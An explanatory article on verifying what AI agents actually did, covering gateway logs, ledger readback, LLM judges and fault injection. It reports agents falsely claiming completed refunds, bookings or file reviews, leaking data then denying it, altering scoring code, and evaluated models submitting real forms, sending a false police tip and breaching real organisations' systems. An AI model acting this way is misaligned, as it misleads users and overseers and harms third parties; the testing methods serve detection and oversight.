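# Establishing what an AI agent actually did: gateway logs, readback from authoritative records and fault injection in operational tests

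## What the test must establish and which records can show it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools over several steps. While a shop's chatbot might only answer a question about the returns policy, an agent can look up the order, refund the customer's card and close the support ticket. It does each of these through a tool call, a structured request to a piece of software with a name, arguments and a returned result. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to carry out its requests and bring back the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls this program the agent harness. Testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

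An operational test has the agent do its intended work in the live system or a faithful copy of it. The tester wants to know what the agent changed and whether it reported this accurately. An agent can tell a customer that a refund has gone through when no money has moved, or move money without mentioning it. To catch such discrepancies, testers log every tool call at a point the agent does not control and check the result against the record that the organisation treats as authoritative. They also use fault injection, which means introducing known errors to see what the agent and the test fail to notice.

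### From decision to report

An action that changes stored data passes through six steps. The agent decides what to do, the harness sends a call, the tool receives it, a backend system commits the change, the tool acknowledges the call, and the agent reports to the user. A commit is the moment the backend stores the change. An acknowledgement is the tool's reply that the request succeeded, and it may be wrong.

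In a constructed example, a customer writes to an online shop that order 1042 arrived broken and asks for her 86 dollars back. The shop's rules allow the refund. Its support agent has a tool, `issue_refund`, which forwards refunds to a payment service, and the payment service keeps a ledger with one entry per refund. When everything works, the model selects `issue_refund` with order 1042 and 86 dollars as the arguments, the harness sends the call, and the tool forwards it to the payment service. The payment service then writes one ledger entry, the tool returns a success message, and the agent tells the customer that it has refunded her 86 dollars.

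The model does little of the work in a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to software, describes how the model selects a tool, a client program sends the request, a server answers, and the client passes the answer to the model. The answer contains some content, often text, and an error flag, `isError`, which the server sets. A value of "false" means that the server registered no error, which doesn't prove that a refund is in the ledger. A tool can also publish a schema for its replies, and the client can check each reply against it, but the check covers only form, so a well-formed confirmation of a refund that never happened will pass. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) defines the agent in its test environment as a proposer. A separate, deterministic component executes a call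 on the database only after checking that the agent owns the tool and that the arguments are admissible.

Any step in the chain can fail. The model can choose order 1024 instead of 1042, and every later step can then correctly process the wrong order. The model can also produce a malformed call, which the server rejects with a protocol error. The standard allows but does not require the client to pass this error to the model, so it may never appear in the model's context. The network can drop the request. The backend can refuse a request that the tool has already accepted, or store more than the request specified.

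Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, illustrate that last case with an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. A trigger (code that a database runs automatically when certain data change) also inserts a notification that nobody approved, and the call still returns success. Later, the acknowledgement can get lost, or the agent can misstate one that did arrive. Zhang and colleagues point out that every component may work properly in such a run. The agent emits a well-formed request, the tool dispatches it and the backend returns success, but these signals show the progress of individual steps, and even together they do not list what changed.

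### Three refunds that go wrong

Suppose first that the tool acknowledges the refund but the payment service never commits it. The tool puts the request in a queue and replies "refund processed". An hour later the payment service rejects the request because the customer has closed her card account. An early HTTP standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, allows for this gap. A server replies with code 201 when it has created what the client asked for, and with 202 when it has accepted a request that it may or may not eventually act on. The standard offers no way to send a corrected code later. A tool that translates a 202 into the word "success" gives the agent a false acknowledgement, and the agent passes it on to the customer. A tester can plant the same error as a quiet fault, which is a well-formed reply with a wrong result.

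In the second failure, the connection drops just after the payment service writes the refund to its ledger, so the acknowledgement is lost. The harness returns a timeout, the agent calls `issue_refund` again, and the payment service writes a second entry. The customer receives 172 dollars.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains such cases by separating the commitment in the outside system from the local record that the step is complete. Either can exist without the other. Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps*, a draft manuscript on managing deployed agents, describes the same gap, in which the provider may already have committed the effect while the worker still waits for confirmation. Making both systems more reliable does not close this gap. The agent cannot distinguish a timeout after a commit from a timeout before one. Jarmak calls the result an unknown state, in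 which nobody can safely establish success or failure. If the agent assumes success, the customer may never get her money, and if it assumes failure and retries, she may get it twice.

The usual protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a caller repeats a request. The payment service can then recognise the repeat and return the first result. This works only if the retry carries the original key. If a harness generates a new key for every call, the payment service treats the retry as a new request and pays again.

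In the third failure, the agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and tells the customer it has refunded 86 dollars, but never calls `issue_refund`. Jarmak retells a practitioner's anecdote that suggests one way this can happen. A coding agent resumed an unfinished job with a nearly complete task list and a clean workspace, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete. Neither it nor the earlier attempt had changed anything. This is one person's account of one incident, but an agent at the shop could make a similar mistake if it picked up a half-finished conversation, found the note "refund approved" and treated the approval as the payment.

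### Four things to compare

The tester can compare four things: the agent's report, the trace, the system of record and the expected result. A mismatch is a disagreement between any two of them. When the agent claims that a task is done but the stored state shows that it is not, the mismatch is a false success. The first and third refunds above are clear examples.

The agent's report establishes what the customer heard, but not what happened to her money. Jarmak explains that an agent writes a progress message from its current context, the text available to the model, without independently checking the system it has been working on. If that context is stale or misleading, the agent can produce a fluent claim that matches the context but misstates the ledger.

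A trace is any time-ordered record of an execution, and two kinds matter here. The first is the transcript, which contains the messages, tool calls and tool results as they appear in the model's context. Anthropic treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, which works as long as there is only one such record. The second is the log of a tool gateway, a separate program that tool calls pass through. The gateway records each call and may block or alter it. Its log can show which calls went out, with what arguments, and what came back, without depending on the agent. Calls that bypass the gateway will not appear in the log.

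Neither the transcript nor the gateway log shows what the backend stored. Jarmak describes an agent that appears to have sent the same payment instruction twice. The transcript usually cannot show whether the first request reached the payment service or whether the service committed it. A gateway log shows whether the request passed the gateway and whether a reply came back, but it cannot record the commit itself, which happens beyond the gateway.

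A trace can also mislead readers by showing what led to a claim without showing whether the claim is true. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on recording agent runs, distinguish what influenced an outcome from what supports a claim. In the first failed refund, anyone who reads the transcript can see that the tool's reply influenced the agent's message to the customer, but the message is false.

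The system of record is the data store that an organisation treats as authoritative for a fact. For refunds at the shop, it is the payment ledger. A readback is a query to the system of record after an action to see whether the intended change is there. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its conversation by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is judged by whether the reservation exists in the database.

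A readback may not show who made a change or why, and it covers only the data queried. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, a tester who reads back the invoice row confirms the payment but misses the notification. A query that returns a net figure can also hide individual entries. If the shop refunded the customer twice and then reversed one refund, her balance would look right, but the ledger would contain three entries.

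The expected result is the tester's statement of what should have changed, in this case one refund of 86 dollars against order 1042 and no other refund. It doesn't show what did change, and it may be wrong, but without it the tester has no grounds for calling two ledger entries an error. Someone other than the agent must write it before the run. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the agent supplies its own standard, the check becomes self-attestation. An agent that picked order 1024 by mistake would say it expected a refund on order 1024, and the ledger would match.

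Zhang and colleagues write the approved changes $A$ and the observed changes $E$ as multisets, collections in which repeated items count separately. For the double refund these are

$$A = \{\{\text{refund}(1042, 86)\}\}, \qquad E = \{\{\text{refund}(1042, 86),\ \text{refund}(1042, 86)\}\}.$$

$E$ and $A$ differ as multisets, but as ordinary sets they would be equal and the comparison would miss the second refund. The comparison has three possible verdicts. It is exact if the tester has observed every change within a boundary fixed in advance and $E = A$, diverged if the observation is complete and $E \neq A$, and indeterminate if the tester cannot establish that the observation is complete. The third verdict prevents a ledger that the tester could not read from counting as a pass.

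Set side by side, the sound refund and the three failures look like this:

| Run | Agent's report | Refund calls in the transcript | Refunds of 86 dollars in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | "I have refunded your 86 dollars" | One call, one success | One |
| Acknowledgement without a commit | The same | One call, one success | None |
| Lost acknowledgement and a retry | The same | A timeout, then a success | Two |
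| No call | The same | None | None |

A tester who reads only the agent's messages will pass all four runs. The transcript shows that a call is missing and suggests a problem with the retry, but it is identical for the sound refund and the one that the payment service never committed. Comparing the ledger with the expected result reveals every failure in the table. However, the ledger alone cannot distinguish the second run from the fourth, and those need different repairs, one in the refund tool and the other in the agent. The tester therefore needs both the transcript and the ledger to tell all four runs apart.

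Agreement between two of these records is weaker evidence when one derives from the other. In the run without a commit, the report and the transcript agree because the agent wrote the report from the transcript. Jarmak makes the same point about the resumed coding agent, whose task list, clean workspace and inherited context all suggested progress but all came from the same failed attempt.

Checking only the ledger can miss a false report to the customer. Suppose the acknowledgement gets lost and the agent, instead of retrying, tells the customer that the refund failed. The ledger correctly contains exactly one refund of 86 dollars, so the run passes, but the customer may well ask for the money again. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that measures of task completion miss cases where the database is correct but the user is misinformed. They sort an agent's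 actions into reading, writing and communicating, and add a test of execution consistency, which checks whether the agent's claims about its actions match the actions it executed.

Some requirements concern only what the agent tells people. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark built on business workflows, compares the final database with an expected state in every case, and also checks such things as whether the agent disclosed a hotel's confidential classification. The tester has to look for such a disclosure in the messages because it does not change the stored data.

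## What a transcript can and cannot show

Most testers start with transcripts because the harness already saves them. As the first failed refund showed, a transcript can look sound even when no money has moved. Researchers have measured how often agents claim success after failing, and how well transcript reviewers, usually other language models, catch these false claims.

### How often agents claim success after failing

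*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes a database of flight bookings, shop orders or phone services. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one and scores the run 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Of the 9,876 runs, 1,730 scored 0.

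Advani then sorted these failures by checking the agent's closing message against lists of phrases. "Has been", "successfully" and "you're all set" counted as claims of completion. "I cannot", "unable to process" and a transfer to a human counted as admissions of failure. A run with a claim and no admission was a false success. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs with both kinds of phrase or neither. As a check, a person labelled 200 of the runs and agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86.

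False successes made up about 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. They made up about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The telecom share may be low because the simulated customer can check the phone service independently and catch a false claim during the conversation. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is a single domain and had just 15 false successes.

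The labels can count a true closing message as a false success, which matters for anyone who wants to reuse the method. Advani compared the wording of the message with the score of the whole run, without checking whether the change the agent claimed was missing from the database. Suppose an agent refunds the right amount, forgets to change the customer's address, and ends with "your refund has been processed". The run fails and the phrase matches, so it counts as a false success although the sentence is true. The same happens when an agent cancels a booking against the rules and then truthfully reports the cancellation.

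A second data set does not rely on the phrase lists. AppWorld tests coding agents on everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a status field, and automatic tests check the stored data. Advani collected 1,879 failed runs with a status, and 75.8% of them were marked "success". Advani excluded runs that ended without a status, as well as two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" whenever they finished. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from 2023 and 2024. The result shows that agents also report false success when no customer is involved, but the narrow subset and older models make it a poor guide to how often current agents do so.

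### Models as judges of transcripts

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trace and decides whether the agent succeeded. It is popular because it works without an expected database state, which few live services have. Advani tested five judges on a sample of the tau2-bench runs and summarised their performance as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge gives every run a score for how likely it is to be a failure. If $s_F$ is the score of a randomly chosen false success and $s_T$ that of a randomly chosen true success, then

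$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_F = s_T).$$

A judge would score 0.5 by guessing and 1 by ranking every false success above every true one. The best score among the five judges was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. Checklists, instructions to go through the transcript turn by turn, and the benchmark's own task specification did not help much. With the specification, which lists the expected actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632.

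Confident language explains part of this. The judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted failure. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, so the judges must also have trouble with the rest of the transcript.

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, giving very common terms less weight. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. They cost almost nothing to run, but they cannot check whether a refund was issued. They learn which phrases tend to accompany failure in a given set of tasks, and these patterns transfer poorly to other domains. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain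 brought one of them back to 0.83.

Advani's AppWorld comparison is less informative than it looks. The classifiers scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but all 1,879 runs were failures. The classifiers were therefore separating agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which is easier than telling a false claim from a true one. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

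The other comparison concerns triage, where a program picks out runs for a person to review. With 10% of runs flagged, the tau2-bench classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, flagging a tenth of the runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. The AUROC comparison is sounder because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

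Among 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the classifier would flag 100, about 50 of them correctly, and miss about 20 false successes. A tester could sensibly use these flags to choose which runs to check first against the ledger. Advani recommends the classifier for triage and advises checking the stored state directly where the stakes are high.

### A stable judge that passes forbidden writes

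*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses the same benchmark to test whether the usual ways of scoring a run agree with each other. Im ran 2,160 new episodes of the airline and retail tasks with two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and scored each episode by several methods. State-based scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares each episode with the expected database and required actions. The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini, given the transcript but not the expected answer. Im also ran this judge with the company's policy document in the prompt.

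Rerunning the judge would have made it look very dependable, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored the same episode twice. But it agreed with state-based scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Nearly all the disagreements were among the 1,007 episodes that state-based scoring failed, of which the judge passed 929.

State-based scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, without seeing the automatic verdicts. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, state-based scoring agreed with their labels in 82% of cases and the judge agreed in 58%. The human labels are also slightly uncertain, because the two annotators work for the same organisation and settled many disagreements in discussion.

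The sample contained 11 forbidden writes, cases in which the agent changed the database when it should not have. In one, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The judge passed all 11 cases, with or without the policy document. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit, so the judge might have missed something. But when given the full transcripts, it still passed 10 cases without the policy and all 11 with it.

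A very small program caught every one. It compares two facts, each a single bit: whether the task called for a write, and whether the trace contains one. An unexpected write or a missing write is an error. Im also tried stronger judges on the 120 hand-labelled episodes, 55 of which the annotators considered correct in every respect. These are the results with full transcripts:

| Method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
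|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit write check | 0 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better than the others. When given the policy, it caught all the forbidden writes, but only because it marked almost every episode as failed, including 40 of the 55 correct ones. A stronger judge is therefore worth using, but its strictness depends heavily on the prompt, so a tester would have to calibrate it against known cases.

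The write check's perfect score is less impressive than it looks in the table. Im defined a forbidden write as one that the annotators rejected and the benchmark did not expect. The check flags every write that the benchmark did not expect, so it could not have missed any. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the decision whether to write was wrong for any reason. The check caught 24 of these, state-based scoring caught 40, and Sol without the policy caught 34. Of the 29 that the check missed, 25 contained an expected write with the wrong content or timing. For example, the check would pass a refund of $68 in place of $86.

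The check also requires specifying in advance whether a write is expected. Im took this from the benchmark's answer key and suggests that a live service could specify it for each type of request. That would work for an address change. But whether a refund request should end in a refund or a refusal depends on when the customer bought the item and what is wrong with it, so somebody has to work out the right answer for each test case.

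Judges do much better with narrower questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, which gave agents 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks. The institutes broke each task into factual yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software). In a sample that people reviewed, the judge's answers matched theirs on 99.3% of criteria in the Singapore set and 95.6% in the Korean set. In one run, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached the employee handbook, and the judge detected that the call that sent the email had no attachment.

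Agents met most of the criteria in this test, so even a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers fairly often. Still, the contrast with Im's results makes sense. The attachment is an argument of a tool call, so the judge can look for it in the trace. Deciding whether an airline's rules permit a cancellation takes interpretation, and Im's human annotators had trouble with it too. The judge and the reviewer also read the same trace, so if a tool's reply is false, both can accept it and agree perfectly.

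### Claims about the agent's own work

Transcripts are most useful when the disputed fact is itself an event in the transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests one such fact, whether an agent opened the files it was supposed to review. Its five scenarios include a security audit of a billing service and a review of a set of mathematical proofs. Each scenario fits in the context of every model tested and contains one to four planted defects. Twelve models did 20 runs per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

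A program then searched the tool results for the text of each file. It used a lenient rule, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had entered the agent's context. A judge received the agent's report and the program's list of files, but not the transcript, and decided whether the report claimed a complete review, admitted a gap or did not mention it. This avoids much of the trouble that Advani and Im found, because the judge only has to interpret the report while the program establishes which files were read.

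In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The share of misleading reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents covered more files when they were required to hand parts of the review to subagents (further agents that they start and supervise). But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose it in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

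Agents that wrongly claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not read everything missed more, 76.8%, but their users had reason to look further.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to agents in general. They shaped the scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The method also shows only that text reached the model. Even the complete reviews missed a third of the defects, so an agent can have a file in its context and still overlook what is in it.

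A transcript can also show that a claim about the outside world is unsupported without proving it false. In one run that Baek and colleagues describe, an agent booking a flight clicks "Pay", skips the step that would show it the next page, and says it can see a message confirming payment. No tool result contains that message, and the browser still shows the payment form. After another click the agent claims to see the reservation details, creates two calendar entries with a reservation number and flight times, and tells the user that the booking is complete. The transcript shows that the agent had no grounds for saying so, but only the booking site's records could show whether the click on "Pay" bought a ticket.

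### Automatic labels on traces

Testers with thousands of traces can't read them all, so they write programs that attach labels such as "verified" or "recovered from the error". *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) examines how accurate such labels are. Eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a slightly wrong result 15% of the time. The experimenters knew every true value, so they could compare what the calculator returned, what the model used next and which label the program assigned.

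One label recorded whether the model had checked a result, which the program judged by looking for a second call with the same expression. If the calculator returns 29 when the answer is 30, and the model carries on with 30, the program records no check even though the error has gone no further. Adeniji and colleagues call it a silent override when a model replaces a wrong result like this, without a new call or a comment. Models silently overrode between 10% and 85% of the errors whose fate could be determined, and Claude Opus 4.8 overrode 57%. The method for finding these overrides is approximate, since it searches for phrases that suggest the model noticed a problem.

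The program also often made the opposite mistake, counting repeated calls from a model stuck in a loop as checking. When one of the researchers reviewed a selection of traces, the "verified" label matched the reviewer's judgement in 67 of 81 cases (83%). But so few of the traces contained any checking that a program that always answered "no" would have matched in 75. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. Two other people then labelled a random sample without seeing the automatic labels, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. Improving the program can therefore bring only limited gains, because people disagree about what counts as checking.

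Even a label with a clear meaning depends on the version of the program that assigns it. Another detector checked whether a wrong value had influenced later steps. Its first version classed 56 of 155 errors in one model's traces as inconclusive. After the researchers changed the program to recognise values restated in text or embedded in longer expressions, the number fell to 6 for the same traces. A tester who reports that agents "verified" 40% of their refunds should therefore state what the program looked for and keep examples that a reader can inspect.

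### What no trace settles alone

Better judges and better labels would remove many of these errors, but some gaps would remain because the trace doesn't contain the facts needed to fill them.

Whether an external system stored a change is the clearest case. Let $J$ be any method that turns a trace $\tau$ into a verdict: a person, a language model or a trained classifier. If a committed refund leaves the trace $\tau_1$, an uncommitted one leaves $\tau_2$, and the two traces are identical, then

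$$\tau_1 = \tau_2 \;\Rightarrow\; J(\tau_1) = J(\tau_2),$$

and the verdict on what the ledger contains is wrong for one of them. With enough past cases, a classifier might learn that one in fifty such acknowledgements is false. It still could not pick out the customer who has not received her money.

Im's write check depends on the same assumption. It counts a write as committed when the trace contains a call to a writing tool and a reply without an error. This is reasonable in tau2-bench, because the tool changes the simulated database directly. At the shop, it would count the refund as committed even though the payment service rejected it.

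False information from a tool that only reads data is just as hard to spot. In a second experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, agents looked up molecular energies that they could not calculate themselves. When the lookup returned a wrong value, the agents used it in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had. Nothing in the agent's context marked the value as wrong. The researchers could count these errors because their own equipment had recorded the true value next to the false one.

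An agent can partly close the gap by looking up the refund after issuing it. The transcript then includes the query and its result, which are evidence about the ledger, but only about what the agent chose to query and only at the time of the query.

A transcript may also omit some of the agent's actions. A refund call in the trace is some evidence that the agent made it, but the absence of one shows that the agent made none only if every route to the payment service is logged. Smyth and colleagues had this problem with subagents, whose activity different coding tools store in different places. They had to collect those records and add them to the main transcript. Otherwise, their program would have marked files that a subagent had read as unopened, and flagged honest agents for overclaiming. Logs can also be false. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates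 AI models, of clear signs of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts.

Someone who has the full log can still give a judge too little of it. Im tested a safeguard in which a language model had to approve each write. To save space, the safeguard gave the model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode the order's status began at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times on the grounds that nothing confirmed the status. In another, the shortened record omitted the step in which the customer proved her identity.

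The reasons for an action are harder to establish than the action. Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, but this may not explain what the model did. One agent in the tests by Baek and colleagues wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in a message to that customer, and afterwards reported that it had informed her without revealing them. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest share of false successes, reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking the database.

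When an agent makes a false claim, the transcript is consistent with several explanations. The agent may have misread a result, lost track of a long task, or learned in training that confident reports earn better scores. Smyth and colleagues discuss training explanations of this kind but say that their experiment does not test them. They therefore define overclaiming as a report that the agent's own records contradict, regardless of intent.

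Some relevant information may exist outside the transcript. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models to predict when a final report would overstate what the agent had done. On average it beat the best LLM judge by 0.086 in AUROC. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack, and a successful prediction does not reveal a motive.

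Finally, a trace records one run under one set of conditions. It doesn't show what the agent would have done if the payment service had timed out, and a successful run may mean only that the agent met no faults. Even under the same conditions, a second run can give a different result. Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 questions twice with the model gpt-oss-20b, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, and the model got 34 of them right in only one of the two runs.

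Comparing traces that happened to contain an error with traces that didn't can also mislead. In the calculator experiment, models that struggled made more calls and so received more wrong results. For one model, runs with at least one wrong result were about 26 percentage points less accurate than runs with none. The difference shrank to 8.4 points when runs were compared only by whether the first call had gone wrong, which was a matter of chance. To learn how an agent responds to a failure, a tester has to cause the failure and decide at random, or by a fixed plan, which runs receive it.

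### The case for reading logs anyway

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers should still read transcripts and not look only at the database. They criticize the common practice of reducing a run to a pass or a fail. A coding agent can pass by copying the solution from the project's history, and a service agent can reach the right database state by a wrong procedure. Some agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and a pass rate counts these failures the same as harmless mistakes.

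A faulty test setup can also cause a low score. In a chemistry experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b answered 52% of the questions correctly with tools that worked properly. The logs showed that the server had often returned the model's tool calls as plain text, so those calls never ran. In the runs that the server handled correctly, the model scored 97%. Inspecting the final answers alone would not have shown which runs the server had mishandled.

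Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in the airline tasks of tau-Bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate, by nearly 50%, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of five attempts. If some of those errors survive in tau2-bench, they affect Advani's and Im's results as well. If the benchmark wrongly failed a correct run that ended with a truthful "your booking has been updated", the run would count as a false success, and a judge that passed it would appear to have made a mistake.

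Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks cannot replace log analysis, because nobody can foresee every shortcut and agents have already altered scoring code in ways the designers did not expect. They also point out that some behaviour does not affect the outcome. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it. This is the reverse of the refund problem, since the outcomes are identical and the traces differ. The argument is strong for tool calls but weaker for motives, because the agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that log analysis is sufficient.

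They do ask testers to decide what they want from a log before reading it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, starts the same way. It separates questions about the agent, such as whether it can solve a coding challenge, from questions about the test, such as whether the evaluation worked as intended. What testers want to learn determines which errors matter. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete a database. Such deletions are rare and a person can quickly confirm each one, so the search should accept false alarms to miss as few deletions as possible.

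## Setting up the environment and writing down the expected result

To check a refund against the payment ledger, the tester needs a ledger that they can read and the agent can change without harming anyone. Before the agent starts, the tester must set up this ledger and write down what it should contain when the agent finishes.

### Simulated tools, an isolated copy or production

The cheapest setting uses simulated tools. Here `issue_refund` is a short program that edits a small invented database, much as the tools in tau2-bench do. Every run can start from the same data, thousands of runs cost little, and a wrong refund harms nobody.

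But a simulation contains only the failures its author thought of. For instance, an acknowledgement without a commit can't happen unless the tester plants one. A simulation may also lack tools that a careful agent would need. To test whether agents check a flight's status before booking it, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, first had to add two lookup tools that were missing from the simulated airline. Cao and colleagues also found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to carry it out.

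An isolated copy runs the shop's actual software on separate machines with invented customers. It includes the queue between the refund tool and the payment service, the database triggers and the retry logic, so false acknowledgements and double refunds can arise without anyone planting them. The shop can't copy its customers' banks, so it has to use a stand-in, which may accept a card that a real bank would reject. A copy built from production isn't isolated if it keeps the production passwords and addresses, because it can still connect to the live systems.

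In production, the tester can buy a cheap item with a test account and ask the agent to refund it. Only production includes the real banks and the current configuration. But an agent that picks the wrong order will refund a real customer, and a fault that the tester injects may also affect real customers. The agent should touch only the test account, but it can still reach other accounts unless its permissions prevent that.

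Tests on live websites have already had effects of this kind. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a separate evaluation on 18 July, Haiku sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, which the police system flagged as spam. Haiku's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September.

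According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Wrong choices, skipped checks, false reports | Faults between real systems | Misleading results |
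| Isolated copy | The same, plus queues, triggers and retries | Real banks, real traffic | A forgotten link to production |
| Production with test accounts | Behaviour of the whole live service | Faults too dangerous to inject | Harm to real customers |

A sensible plan would do most runs in the simulation, study lost acknowledgements and delayed commits in the copy, and issue a few low-value refunds in production to check whether the copy behaves the same way.

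### Verifying the environment

Testers can be wrong about whether an environment is isolated, and the mistake can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises the company ran, in which a model searches a practice network for a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, which neither Anthropic nor its outside testing partner, Irregular, had noticed. In some runs the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies.

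Anthropic found the error only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything.

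In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its review had missed. One of them was a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The misconfiguration had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

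The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines before the first run would probably have exposed the problem. Anthropic lists validating every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

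Transcripts were also an unreliable guide because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what the models believed, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on them. It also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed one incident because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as having no real stakes. A connection test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

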